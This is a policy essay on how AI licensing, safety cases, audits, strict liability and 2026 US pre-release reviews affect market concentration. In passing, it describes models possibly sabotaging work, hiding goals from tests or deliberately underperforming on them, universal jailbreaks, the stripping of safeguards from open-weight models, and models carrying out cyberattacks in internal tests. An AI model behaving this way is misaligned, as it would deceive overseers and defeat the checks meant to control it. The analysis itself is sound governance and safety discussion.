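Plan A's chips would eventually let either the US or the Chinese government halt a data centre's work at any time. Keep the Future Human mentions another possibility, in which a chip runs only with signed permission from N out of M governors. Any N of them can then keep it running, and any M − N + 1 can stop it. Plan A in effect has two governors who must both agree, so either can stop the chip. If three of five governors must agree, it takes three to stop it.

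Suppose each governor has a 10 per cent chance of abusing the power to block a company, independently of the others. The chance of an unfair block is 19 per cent under the two-governor rule and less than 1 per cent under the three-of-five rule. Allied governments do not decide independently, so the real difference would be smaller. Under the three-of-five rule, three governors would also have to agree to stop a system that really was dangerous.

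Many people worry that controls like these would invite authoritarian rule. Aguirre replies that the rules would affect only a few large companies, and that oversight could be limited to telemetry (records of how much the chips are used), without access to anyone's data or models. Outsiders could inspect the monitoring software. He adds that the limits are compatible with more decentralised or public kinds of AI because they apply to hardware.

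This addresses concerns about surveillance better than concerns about control. A governor that sees only usage data can't censor a particular question, but it can identify who owns a cluster that needs permission and refuse it. Decentralised AI would be possible under such a system, as long as the governor kept approving the larger clusters. The rules would also apply to smaller groups over time. A cluster of 10^18 FLOP per second cost about $32 million at 2025 prices, and if chips became 1.65 times as efficient each year, it would cost $2.6 million five years later. Aguirre acknowledges that as hardware became cheaper, the rules would cover ever smaller clusters, perhaps even single chips.

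Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's chip rules to those for addictive medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers must register and accept inspections. Those rules annoy doctors and patients but have not produced a dictatorship. The comparison works for registration and inspection but not for disabling chips already in use, because officials have no such power over pills already supplied to pharmacies. The Trump administration had already told chipmakers in January 2026 to check who their customers are and how securely those customers' own customers keep the chips.

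In a footnote, Aguirre concedes that within a country the system "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation". He still thinks it much safer than nationalising the most powerful AI itself through a merger between governments and the leading AI companies. That is plausible if the governor can only permit or block computation, but less so if it can attach conditions to each renewal, because a government could then direct a private company's work without owning it.

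## Safety cases, audits and strict liability

A developer must produce evidence to get a safety case approved, whereas it can comply with a compute cap just by keeping its compute under the limit. Established companies have been collecting such evidence for years.

Carmakers, hospitals and the owners of high-rise buildings already use safety cases, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes. A system's owner has to keep its safety case up to date for as long as the system is in service. In frontier AI, the nearest published equivalent is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The February edition is more than 100 pages long and covers four dangers: sabotage by AI models, AI that automates research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

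Anthropic called its pilot safety case a "risk report" because it wasn't claiming to have reached a specific level of risk set in advance, which a regulator would require. Anthropic wrote the pilot to find out what would go wrong in preparing a real case, and to practise having outsiders review one, before its own policy required this. A newcomer would probably not get this practice before its actual application.

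### The claim and the evidence

The part of the February report on sabotage claims that Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by tampering with the work of the organisations that use it. Four smaller claims support this:

1. Anthropic's usual training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
2. Tests found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6.
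3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests.
4. It can't reason secretly or carry out long plans well enough to do great harm while Anthropic is monitoring it.

Any company can copy these four claims, but the evidence for them is harder to get. For the first claim, Anthropic notes that customers used its previous model, Opus 4.5, widely and in important work without any warning signs, and that Opus 4.6 is similar in training and ability. The argument "relies crucially" on that experience, which a company releasing its first model doesn't have. Such a company could compare its model with a competitor's, but it couldn't show that the two had similar training, because the competitor keeps its methods secret. Anthropic couldn't use the argument either if its next model were far more capable than the last.

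Other evidence depends on specialist staff. Anthropic's researchers have deliberately trained misaligned models, and found that small changes to normal training don't easily produce a model with consistent bad goals. The company also had Opus 4.5 read the code of its training environments and score each from 0 to 100 for how much it might encourage a model to seek power, and none scored above 18. A newcomer could rent a model to do the same, but might have to show its training code to a competitor.

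Evidence on biological weapons is easier to obtain. In one trial, participants had two days to plan how to acquire such a weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on a rubric marked by the consultancy Deloitte, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent. That is about 2.5 times as much, below Anthropic's threshold for concern of 2.8 times. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6, because it already applies its stronger safeguards to every model at least as capable as Opus 4. It saves these expensive trials for weaker models that might not need those safeguards. A newcomer without strong safeguards would therefore have to pay for a trial that a leading developer such as Anthropic can skip.

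The safeguards include classifiers, programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a trick that defeats the classifiers on almost any question in the dangerous area. More than 100 outside testers a month have tried to find one, and contractors search the dark web for more. A newcomer could afford this, since ten full bounties would cost $450,000. But it could not buy Anthropic's record of running the classifiers from May 2025 to February 2026 without learning of a publicly known universal jailbreak.

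Security costs more. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, suggests that licences could require developers to train models only on secure hardware in secure facilities. If data centres hold their own licences, a start-up can rent space in a licensed one instead of building its own, although it may well be renting from Microsoft or Google.

Large developers also have more to explain. Anthropic's staff use Claude to write code and do safety research, so the report has to cover its internal models and eight ways one of them might commit sabotage. A newcomer selling a passive tool could leave most of that out. The newcomer's disadvantage is largest if it wants to sell a general assistant that might be able to explain how to make a weapon.

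### Finding an auditor

An auditor then checks the safety case. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, calls this check a confirmatory assessment when the auditor examines how the developer ran its own tests and whether the results support the developer's conclusions.

Such checks can be demanding. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, where Anthropic called the risk very low. METR objected that Anthropic had relied on a small and badly framed staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of what had emerged since Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a whole field. A developer waiting for permission to release a model can't offer that kind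 of evidence. An established company can at least use the model internally first, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6.

Few organisations can do this work. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the company's monitoring software. Donations help pay for METR's staff, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some evaluators now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and often share one connection with a usage limit. Companies give access voluntarily, and a former METR researcher said evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side".

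A law that made audits compulsory would solve the access problem but increase the demand for auditors. Auditors would probably serve the leading developers first, because their models are the most dangerous and the most interesting to study. A developer behind the leaders could wait months for an auditor before its application reached the regulator.

Concentration among developers also makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. In other industries, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, a client that pays more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees is typically a threat to its independence. If all clients pay the same, an auditor needs at least seven to keep each below 15 per cent. There are only about five frontier developers, so the auditor would have to take on smaller developers or other kinds of work. A rule that drove followers out of the market would therefore leave auditors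 more dependent on the leaders.

Auditors also risk lawsuits, for instance from a developer whose share price falls after a bad report. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that they may turn down the riskiest systems because the possible damages are so large compared with their fees. It proposes legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. Without this protection, an auditor might prefer a well-known client to a start-up whose methods it has never seen.

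### The decision, and the next model

Aguirre's plan requires approval country by country. A company with lawyers in 30 countries can apply in all of them at once. A start-up would probably begin with one or two and sell to fewer customers while it waited for approval in the rest.

The regulator also has to decide how much certainty to demand. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors to audits that can rule out serious deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible. If a regulator insisted on them, no company could get a licence, and development might stop at the existing models. If it accepted less assurance from companies it already trusted, the requirement would be hardest on companies it did not know, as seems to happen with inexperienced makers of medical devices.

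Approval doesn't last long, because an audit can be out of date within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it. Anthropic publishes a new risk report every three to six months. The August edition has 186 pages and raises its estimate of sabotage risk from "very low" to "low" after the company's models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that Anthropic admitted to a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. A long record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, so a regulator should not give a company too much credit for one.

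Accidents teach a developer what to test. Anthropic says its pre-release checks did not detect misalignment as severe as the cybersecurity incidents revealed. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise that a model can't solve without breaking the rules. A newcomer that has never had such an accident may not think of that test, but a regulator that has read Anthropic's report will probably ask for it.

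### Models that nobody can recall

A developer of closed models can argue that its safeguards prevent harm even if the model could be dangerous, but an open-weight developer can't. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain that users can switch off any filter that comes with an open-weight model and retrain it to remove its refusals, without the developer seeing. They compare two OpenAI releases. After an update made GPT-4o too flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

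Anthropic once predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak for its models would be available at most 10 to 20 per cent of the time, because it would notice and fix each one. An open-weight model, by contrast, is permanently exposed once somebody publishes a version without safeguards.

An open-weight developer therefore has to show that its model can't do serious harm even after an expert has tampered with it. There are a few ways to make that more likely:

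- **Filtering the training data.** Casper and colleagues cite a method of removing dangerous biology that used less than 1 per cent of the compute needed for training. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, that is at most about $560,000. But filtering didn't work when OpenAI researchers tried it on gpt-oss, and a developer may find out only after training. A leader can afford to train again, but a follower might not.
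- **Making the model forget.** According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of retraining by an attacker, which would take little computing power.
- **Releasing in stages.** The developer can first offer the model through its own service, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later. This produces some of the experience that Anthropic relies on, but the developer needs chips to run the service and loses time.

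Many open-weight developers would need to improve their testing substantially. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that the leading ones tested their models rigorously, and they seemed to run the tests they did with the safeguards still in place.

Followers, unlike leaders, can argue that a new open model adds little danger if people can already download one that is just as capable. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Other leading open models did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). If the regulator counts only the added risk, almost any model slightly behind the best open one could pass. But each developer could go a little further than the last, and the total risk would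 keep growing. If the regulator instead counts each model's risk on its own, all of them might fail.

As models improve, fewer open ones will pass the second test, while closed developers could keep selling equally capable models behind classifiers. Competition would suffer most in the market for tools a few months behind the frontier, where open models now keep prices down. This is probably the clearest case of a safety requirement that would increase concentration, though the danger may justify it.

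### Strict liability

Courts usually make a company pay for an accident only if the company was careless. Keep the Future Human proposes dropping that condition for AI systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous. Liability would also be "joint and several", meaning a victim could collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible.

A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability by qualifying for one of several safe harbours. It could get an agency or an accredited auditor to approve a safety case showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or so safe that the expected harm is negligible. It could also keep its compute to a tenth of the caps or less, which means at most 10^26 FLOP for training. Small developers could qualify this way easily, because they would need only credible estimates of their compute. Most Tool AI should qualify too. But a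 passive system has to stay passive "even under modest modification", which would exclude most open-weight models.

People make opposite predictions about which firms strict liability favours. One is that it favours large firms, which can insure themselves or get cheap insurance. The other is that it favours firms with little money, which would go bankrupt before paying in full. Which is right depends on the size of the accident. If p is the chance of an accident in a year, D the damage and W everything the company owns, then:

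expected payment = p × the smaller of D and W

Take a company with $100 billion and another with $500 million, each with a 1 per cent chance of an accident every year.

| | Company with $100 billion | Company with $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment, $200 million accident | $2 million a year | $2 million a year |
| Expected payment, $10 billion accident | $100 million a year | $5 million a year |
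| Saving from halving the risk of the $10 billion accident | $50 million a year | $2.5 million a year |

Both companies have the same expected loss from the smaller accident, but the large one can bear the loss without insurance. The small one would lose 40 per cent of what it owns, so it will want insurance. If the insurer has no record to go on, assumes a 3 per cent risk and adds 50 per cent for its own costs and profit, the premium is $9 million, four and a half times the large company's expected loss. The first prediction is therefore right in this range.

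For the $10 billion accident, the small company faces a twentieth of the large one's expected cost, because its victims would bear the rest. The second prediction is correct in this case, which is bad for safety. A safety programme that costs $5 million a year and halves the risk would save the large company money overall, but the small one would lose money on it.

The safe harbour makes this worse. Suppose the victims could prove fault in half of all accidents. Approval would then save the large company $50 million a year and the small one $2.5 million. If preparing and renewing a safety case costs $5 million a year, only the large company will apply, and the regulator will never review the small company's safety case, which is the one it most needs to check.

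Joint liability reduces the small firm's advantage. If a start-up with $10 million runs an autonomous agent on a leading developer's model and causes $1 billion of damage, the victims can collect the other $990 million from the developer if a court finds it responsible too. A developer facing this risk will want to know who its customers are, and may charge small ones more or refuse them.

A government could instead require every covered company to buy insurance. If the annual risk of a $1 billion loss were 1 per cent and insurers charged twice the expected loss, cover would cost each company $20 million a year. In the entry model, this cost drove out about a third of the small firms and hardly any of the large ones. Compulsory insurance removes the advantage of having too few assets to pay damages, but it increases concentration by driving out small firms.

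All this assumes that companies can buy insurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that some insurers are starting to exclude harm from AI, while others offer special policies. It predicts that insurance will work better for everyday failures than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that insurers need trusted outside assessments before they can price catastrophic risk. If so, strict liability depends on the same few auditors as the safety case. Until there are more auditors, strict liability will probably favour large companies when accidents are moderate and do too little about catastrophic ones.

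### Making safety cheaper to prove

Shared tests would save each developer from paying to invent its own. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of tests, and the Safety Gap Toolkit lets anyone test an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Good test questions cost more than the software. One evaluation company told Axios that a hard cybersecurity test would need unpublished flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. A hundred would cost $5–10 million, or $0.5–1 million per developer if ten shared the test. The organisers would have to keep the questions secret, because a model trained on them would pass without being safe.

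Safety case templates would help newcomers less. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts claims and arguments into reusable types, such as arguments that a system is no worse than an existing one. Templates like these could save a newcomer some consultants' fees and make cases easier for regulators to compare. But most of the cost is in producing the evidence, and a newcomer would still need a safe earlier system to make that kind of comparison.

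Public or pooled money could pay for the safety evidence. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments, because donations are too small and unpredictable. If those companies paid in proportion to revenue and companies behind the frontier could use the fund for free, the largest developers would bear most of the cost, and auditors would no longer rely on direct payment from the companies they check. One publicly funded test of a popular open-weight model could also serve every start-up that makes only small changes to it.

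But money won't produce auditors immediately. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests training and accrediting academics, including graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would license independent organisations to check developers' safety frameworks. Developers' duties would vary with their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), so the smallest would not compete with the largest for the same few auditors.

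A deadline for the regulator's decision would make it easier for a follower to plan and raise money, but its value depends on what happens if the regulator misses it. If a missed deadline counts as refusal, the applicant gains only an earlier answer. If it counts as approval, an overworked agency might let a dangerous model through, or refuse doubtful applications at the last minute to be safe, and newcomers would get more of those refusals. The time limit should also start when the developer applies for an audit, not when it submits one, or most of the waiting could happen before the limit applies.

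Small companies would benefit most from a lighter safety case for systems that are demonstrably narrow. The developer of a protein-structure model could show that the model does nothing else and test it only for misuse in biology, without having to prove that it has no hidden goals. The regulator would still have to ask what the system is for, because a narrow model can be harmful if, for example, it designs viruses.

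Showing that a product is narrow is harder when it runs on a general model. A contract-checking tool may answer only questions about contracts, but the model underneath can still answer questions about viruses. A three-person start-up that makes such a tool can't test the model properly, and shouldn't have to if the model's supplier already has an approved safety case. The start-up could cite that case and test only what it had changed. The regulator would need to make suppliers share the relevant parts of their safety cases on equal terms, because a supplier with its own contract-checking tool could otherwise withhold them.

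## Officials deciding which models are released, and to whom

The United States has no licensing law for AI models, but in 2026 its officials began deciding which models companies could release and who could use them first. This practice is the closest real-world parallel to the frontier licensing that Aguirre and ControlAI propose.

A company, Anthropic, was the first to restrict access. In April 2026, it announced Mythos but offered the model only to selected organisations because of its strong hacking abilities. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose these organisations through Project Glasswing and that OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak.

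The safety argument for selective release is that a model able to find software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so giving defenders early access lets them repair the flaws before criminals can look for them. But organisations outside the programme had to wait, and no rule obliged Anthropic to offer access on equal terms or explain a refusal. Even without a licensing law, the most powerful tools may not be for sale to everyone, so a licensing regime should be compared with a market in which companies already choose their customers.

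Competition limits a company's power to decide who can use powerful models. Suppose three companies have equally good models and each rejects 30 per cent of applicants. If they decide independently, only 2.7 per cent of applicants are rejected by all three. If one government office approves customers for all three companies and is just as strict, 30 per cent get no access. The real difference would be smaller, because the companies would have similar worries and reject many of the same applicants. And while only one company has such a model, the applicants it rejects have no alternative, with or without a government office.

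### A voluntary order and a compulsory one

In late April, White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for vetting models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A draft order in May allowed 90 days for a voluntary review before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that President Trump called off the signing about three hours beforehand, after a phone call from David Sacks.

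On June 2, Trump signed a version with a 30-day review, Executive Order 14409. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
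3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the order sets no limit on how long partners can then have the model before the public does. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" and gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

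Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, and the order as a ban on its use by foreigners. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, probably because a company that serves the public online can't easily tell which of its users are foreigners. More than 100 American institutions then regained access, and the controls ended on June 30, after 18 days.

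The legal basis was weak. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog suggests that the export rules apply awkwardly to model access. The department could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

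On June 26, while the controls on Anthropic were still in place, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch but was acting at the government's request. Officials cleared a broad release about 12 days later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, and that under such a threat a programme is voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the other side of politics, reached much the same conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview.

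The export order showed companies that officials had a way to stop them other than the review. It can't have been a penalty for skipping the review, because the review framework did not yet exist. The ban was shorter than a full review, but on June 12 nobody could be sure how long it would last, and it took away a product that customers were already using.

A simple calculation shows why a company might volunteer. Suppose it expects a review to cost 30 days, and thinks that skipping the review brings a probability q of a ban lasting B days. It does better to accept the review if

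q × B > 30

If a company fears a 180-day ban, any probability above one in six is enough to make the voluntary review worthwhile. So a threat that officials will probably never carry out can still make the review close to compulsory. Industry executives told the *Wall Street Journal* that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*).

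There is a reasonable case for the government's actions. The Center for American Progress accepts that the restriction on Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. Frazier and Rozenshtein defended even the 90-day draft in May. They acknowledged that it would delay American companies and let officials pick winners, but thought the danger of cyberattacks justified this. They argued that without a settled process, the government would still get access to models, but through private contacts and on terms that varied by case. This argument gained some support in June, when officials restricted both companies' models before they had finished writing the process.

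### A framework that few people have read

Officials finished the framework at the end of July and went through it with companies at the White House on August 4. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. The government did not publish the framework, and companies that were not invited "remain in the dark", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

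Outsiders know about the framework only through people who attended. Axios reports that it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security, but that it doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have only limited access. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is responsible.

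Ramkumar confirms that open-weight models from American companies are exempt. A model is covered if it reaches the state of the art in cybersecurity and hacking on performance tests. That would probably include models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to submit anything.

The exemption for open-weight models may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models to the review. Xinhua, China's state news agency, adds in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that an exempt model might later have to undergo review if it made a breakthrough in capability. A developer of open models therefore can't be confident that the exemption will still apply to its most capable models.

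In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, 28 organisations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. The signatories included conservative groups such as Americans for Prosperity and consumer groups such as Public Citizen. They accepted that the government may need to keep some parts secret but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They warned that sharing the framework with only the largest companies could distort the market, make regulatory capture easier and "entrench the use of models created by the largest AI labs". They also wanted Congress to see the framework before writing a law on the same subject.

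The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for the text. It objects that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers can use them, without oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). One of the founders who supported the suit was Arthur Rothrock, whose company sells AI litigation software to lawyers (Rothrock, 2026, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*). Such a company may never train a frontier model, but its product could depend on when it can get access to one.

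The government replied on October 30 that it would release none of the 30 records it listed on its AI pre-release review framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records total 60 pages. One is the framework itself, which is seven pages long. Another is a draft executive order from May 24, which the government identified as its record on the legal authority for the framework.

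In the other 28 records, almost all emails, officials tell AI labs which trusted partners they have cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials sent about one every three days from June 25 to September 17. The government withheld the records partly because the names came from confidential customer lists that the labs had submitted. This suggests that labs propose customers and officials approve them, which fits Constantin's account of a July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed approval for their partner lists. Something like customer licensing was therefore already routine for early access to the most powerful models.

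### Thirty days out of a three-month lead

The review could make the market less concentrated because it delays only the leaders. A 30-day delay is about a third of their 93-day lead over the best open-weight model. The table compares three delays with the leads Raschka measured.

| Lead over the open-weight model | 12 days (GPT-5.6's limited preview) | 30 days (June order) | 90 days (May draft) |
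|---|---|---|---|
| 64 days (Kimi, a month earlier) | 19% | 47% | All of it |
| 93 days (Kimi, December) | 13% | 32% | 97% |
| 177 days (Amazon's Ergo, December) | 7% | 17% | 51% |

The May draft would have seriously disadvantaged the leaders. With a 90-day delay, customers could have downloaded a model about as good as the leaders' newest almost as soon as the leaders could sell theirs.

But these percentages assume that followers work independently of the leaders. Suppose a leader finishes a model on day 0 and would normally release it that day, and a follower would match it on day 93. A review delays the leader's release to day 30. If the follower works independently, it still finishes on day 93, and the lead shrinks to 63 days. If the follower trains on the released model's answers, it can't start until day 30 and finishes on day 123, so the lead is still 93 days. Most followers probably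 do some of both, so the review is likely to shorten the lead by less than a third.

Other details of the review affect the size of the gain. Officials asked for models as close to public release as possible, so a company can't get most of the review done while the model is still training. Nolan points out that the rule seems to restrict a company's own use of its model while officials evaluate it. Leading developers use their best models to do research, so limiting employees' access could hurt a leader more than the delayed sales. If so, the review slows the leader's next model as well as this one.

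The review has less effect on competition among the leaders. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each wait 30 days, the gaps between them stay the same. SpaceX and Meta would gain 30 days on all three as long as their closed models remain outside the definition.

How long the exemption lasts depends on what "state-of-the-art" means. If it means close to the best model in existence, the threshold rises as the leaders improve, and a company that stays a few months behind never reaches it. If it means a fixed score on the NSA's test, every company that keeps improving will eventually reach it, so the exemption is only a temporary advantage. The executive order refers to a threshold on a classified test, which could be either kind. A company just behind the leaders can't tell whether its next model will need a review, though it has to decide months in advance how to train and sell it.

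Even where the review does help followers, customers wait a month longer for the best model, though they then have more models of similar quality to choose from. A company that wants to fix its software before an attack might prefer a monopolist's model today to a choice of three next month.

Foreign customers have a different reason to turn to followers. After June 12, they knew that the American government could cut off a model they relied on. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a company has already downloaded, which is dangerous when criminals have it but useful to a foreign bank. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could help Chinese rivals win foreign customers for competing models. That would be a setback for American policy but would make the world market less concentrated.

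### What secrecy and contacts are worth

Secret criteria have the opposite effect, because they give an advantage to companies that have talked to the officials. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI first heard of the plans about three months before the August meeting. A start-up without an invitation could learn about the framework only from the press.

Knowing what reviewers look for is worth money, because a lower chance of approval acts like a higher fixed cost. Suppose the fixed cost is $1 billion. A company with this knowledge might have a 95 per cent chance of clearance in time for a profitable launch, so it would have to earn $1.05 billion when cleared to break even on average. An equally good company that has to guess might have an 80 per cent chance and need $1.25 billion. The knowledge would then be worth about $200 million, far more than any estimate of the paperwork's cost.

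At present, this disadvantage affects few companies, because the framework does not cover most of those absent from the discussions. It would affect a new closed developer about to reach the frontier, which is the kind of company most likely to challenge the leaders. If officials ended the open-weight exemption without publishing the criteria, it would affect many more companies.

Exempting open models from review could put them at a disadvantage if customers treat a review as a mark of quality. Some people in the industry told Nolan that leaving out open models could push customers towards "government-approved" closed ones. Websites' preference for Google after the GDPR suggests that this could happen. A company that uses a cheap open model to sort its invoices has little reason to care whether it has been reviewed. The review tests for hacking ability, not accuracy or privacy, so it isn't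 good evidence that a product works well, but customers who can't read the framework may not know that.

Open-weight developers are unsure whether they may submit a model at all, so they can't clear up the confusion by volunteering. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption on the grounds that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties, so treating them identically would produce paperwork without equal protection. This argument holds for the review's second stage, because giving chosen partners early access makes little sense for a model that anyone will soon be able to copy. It is less convincing for the first stage, because testing a model's hacking ability before release is more useful when nobody can recall the model afterward.

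The choice of trusted partners can also concentrate other markets. If two companies check banks' software for flaws and one can use a model like Mythos a month before the other, it will find flaws that its competitor misses, and some banks will switch to it. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that those outside the chosen group may also be less prepared for new kinds of attack. A large company that already buys from Anthropic or OpenAI is more likely to be on the customer lists that officials see. A small one has to persuade the lab to nominate it and then the government to approve it.

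Officials could also use their discretion to reward friends. In one hypothetical example from the Center for American Progress, the government clears the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, for early access before an election. In another, a president blocks one company's model but clears one from a competitor that his family has invested in. Nobody has shown that officials chose partners for political reasons. But the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over its contract before the Commerce Department restricted the company's models. Since the criteria are secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials treated Anthropic more strictly because its models were more dangerous or because they disliked the company.

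This uncertainty harms competition even if every decision is honest. Companies that believe favour matters will spend money on contacts in Washington, and the largest companies can spend the most. Investors will prefer companies on good terms with the administration. These effects would not be visible in market shares at first.

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31,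 2027.

The six companies are the five that Epoch AI places at the frontier of AI compute and the main supplier of their chips. Because the accord places no obligations on companies behind the frontier, it is better for competition than a law that applies to every company. Unlike the review framework, the accord also has public deadlines, so outsiders can check whether the companies have met them.

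A critic could reply that the companies are promising little. Most leading developers already have safety teams, and nobody can fine a company for breaking a voluntary commitment. The companies must also choose auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so they may hire firms without knowing exactly what those firms will have to check.

The accord could still affect smaller companies by making auditors harder to hire. There are few auditors, and six rich clients with the same deadline will take up much of their time, so a smaller company that wants an audit to reassure its customers may have to wait. An auditor needs seven clients paying equal fees to stay independent, so a firm that audited only these six would be one short.

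The January standards will probably matter more than the audits. If they are public and describe results, such as keeping a log of every employee who uses an unreleased model, a small company can copy them cheaply. If they describe the departments and committees that a large company already has, they could become a barrier to entry as soon as government buyers or insurers start to ask for them. Such requests can turn an accord among six companies into an industry standard without a vote in Congress.

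### What published rules would change

Publishing the criteria would help smaller companies most. A developer could test its model against them before spending money on a launch, and its investors could judge the chance of approval. In the example above, if publication raised an outsider's chance of approval from 80 to 95 per cent, the $200 million disadvantage would disappear.

The strongest reason for secrecy is that a company that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them deliberately, to hide dangerous abilities. A detailed list of those abilities might also help criminals. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish which abilities it tests, who decides, how long each step takes and what a company can do about a bad result. It has instead said that it can't release any part of the 60 pages.

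A deadline limits the harm from delay only if the reviewers can meet it. In steady conditions, the average number of models under review is the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each review takes. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent period in which companies released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would have an average of six models under review if each review took 90 days, and two if each took 30. If the staff could examine only one model at a time and each review took 30 days, they would finish three in 90 days while six arrived, and the queue would keep growing. Somebody would then have to decide which model went first, and taking applications in order would prevent favouritism in that decision.

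The order's 30-day limit also excludes the early-access period for trusted partners, so officials could meet it every time and still delay a launch for months. A useful deadline would run from submission to public release, and any extension would require a separate decision and a written reason.

Written reasons can also help newcomers. Today, only companies that have been through reviews know what satisfied the officials. If the government published a summary of each decision, without the secret technical details, newcomers could learn from earlier reviews. Publishing the list of trusted partners after a model's general release would let outsiders see whether large customers or political allies always came first. The government's claim that these lists are commercial secrets would be weaker after the release, though some partners may not want hackers to know which tools they use.

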